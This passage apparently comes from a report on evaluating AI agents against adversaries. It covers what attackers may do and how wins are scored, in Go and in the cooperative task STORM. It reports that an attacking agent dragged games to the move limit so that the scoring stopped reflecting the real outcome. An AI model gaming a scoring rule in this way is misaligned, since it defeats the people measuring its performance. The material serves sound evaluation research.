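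Finally, the evaluator must decide what the attacker may do and what counts as a win. In Go, the attacker may make any legal move, but the scoring still needs care. At one stage, the gift attacker dragged games out to the move limit, where the score might not reflect how the game would have ended. After the researchers began counting these games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%, then to zero when they increased the penalty.

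In a cooperative task, an unrestricted attacker can reduce every agent's score to zero, as happened in STORM, so the tester should compare agents using rational adversaries. The unrestricted attack is still useful if the agent may meet a saboteur after deployment, because it measures how much the agent can achieve without that partner's help.
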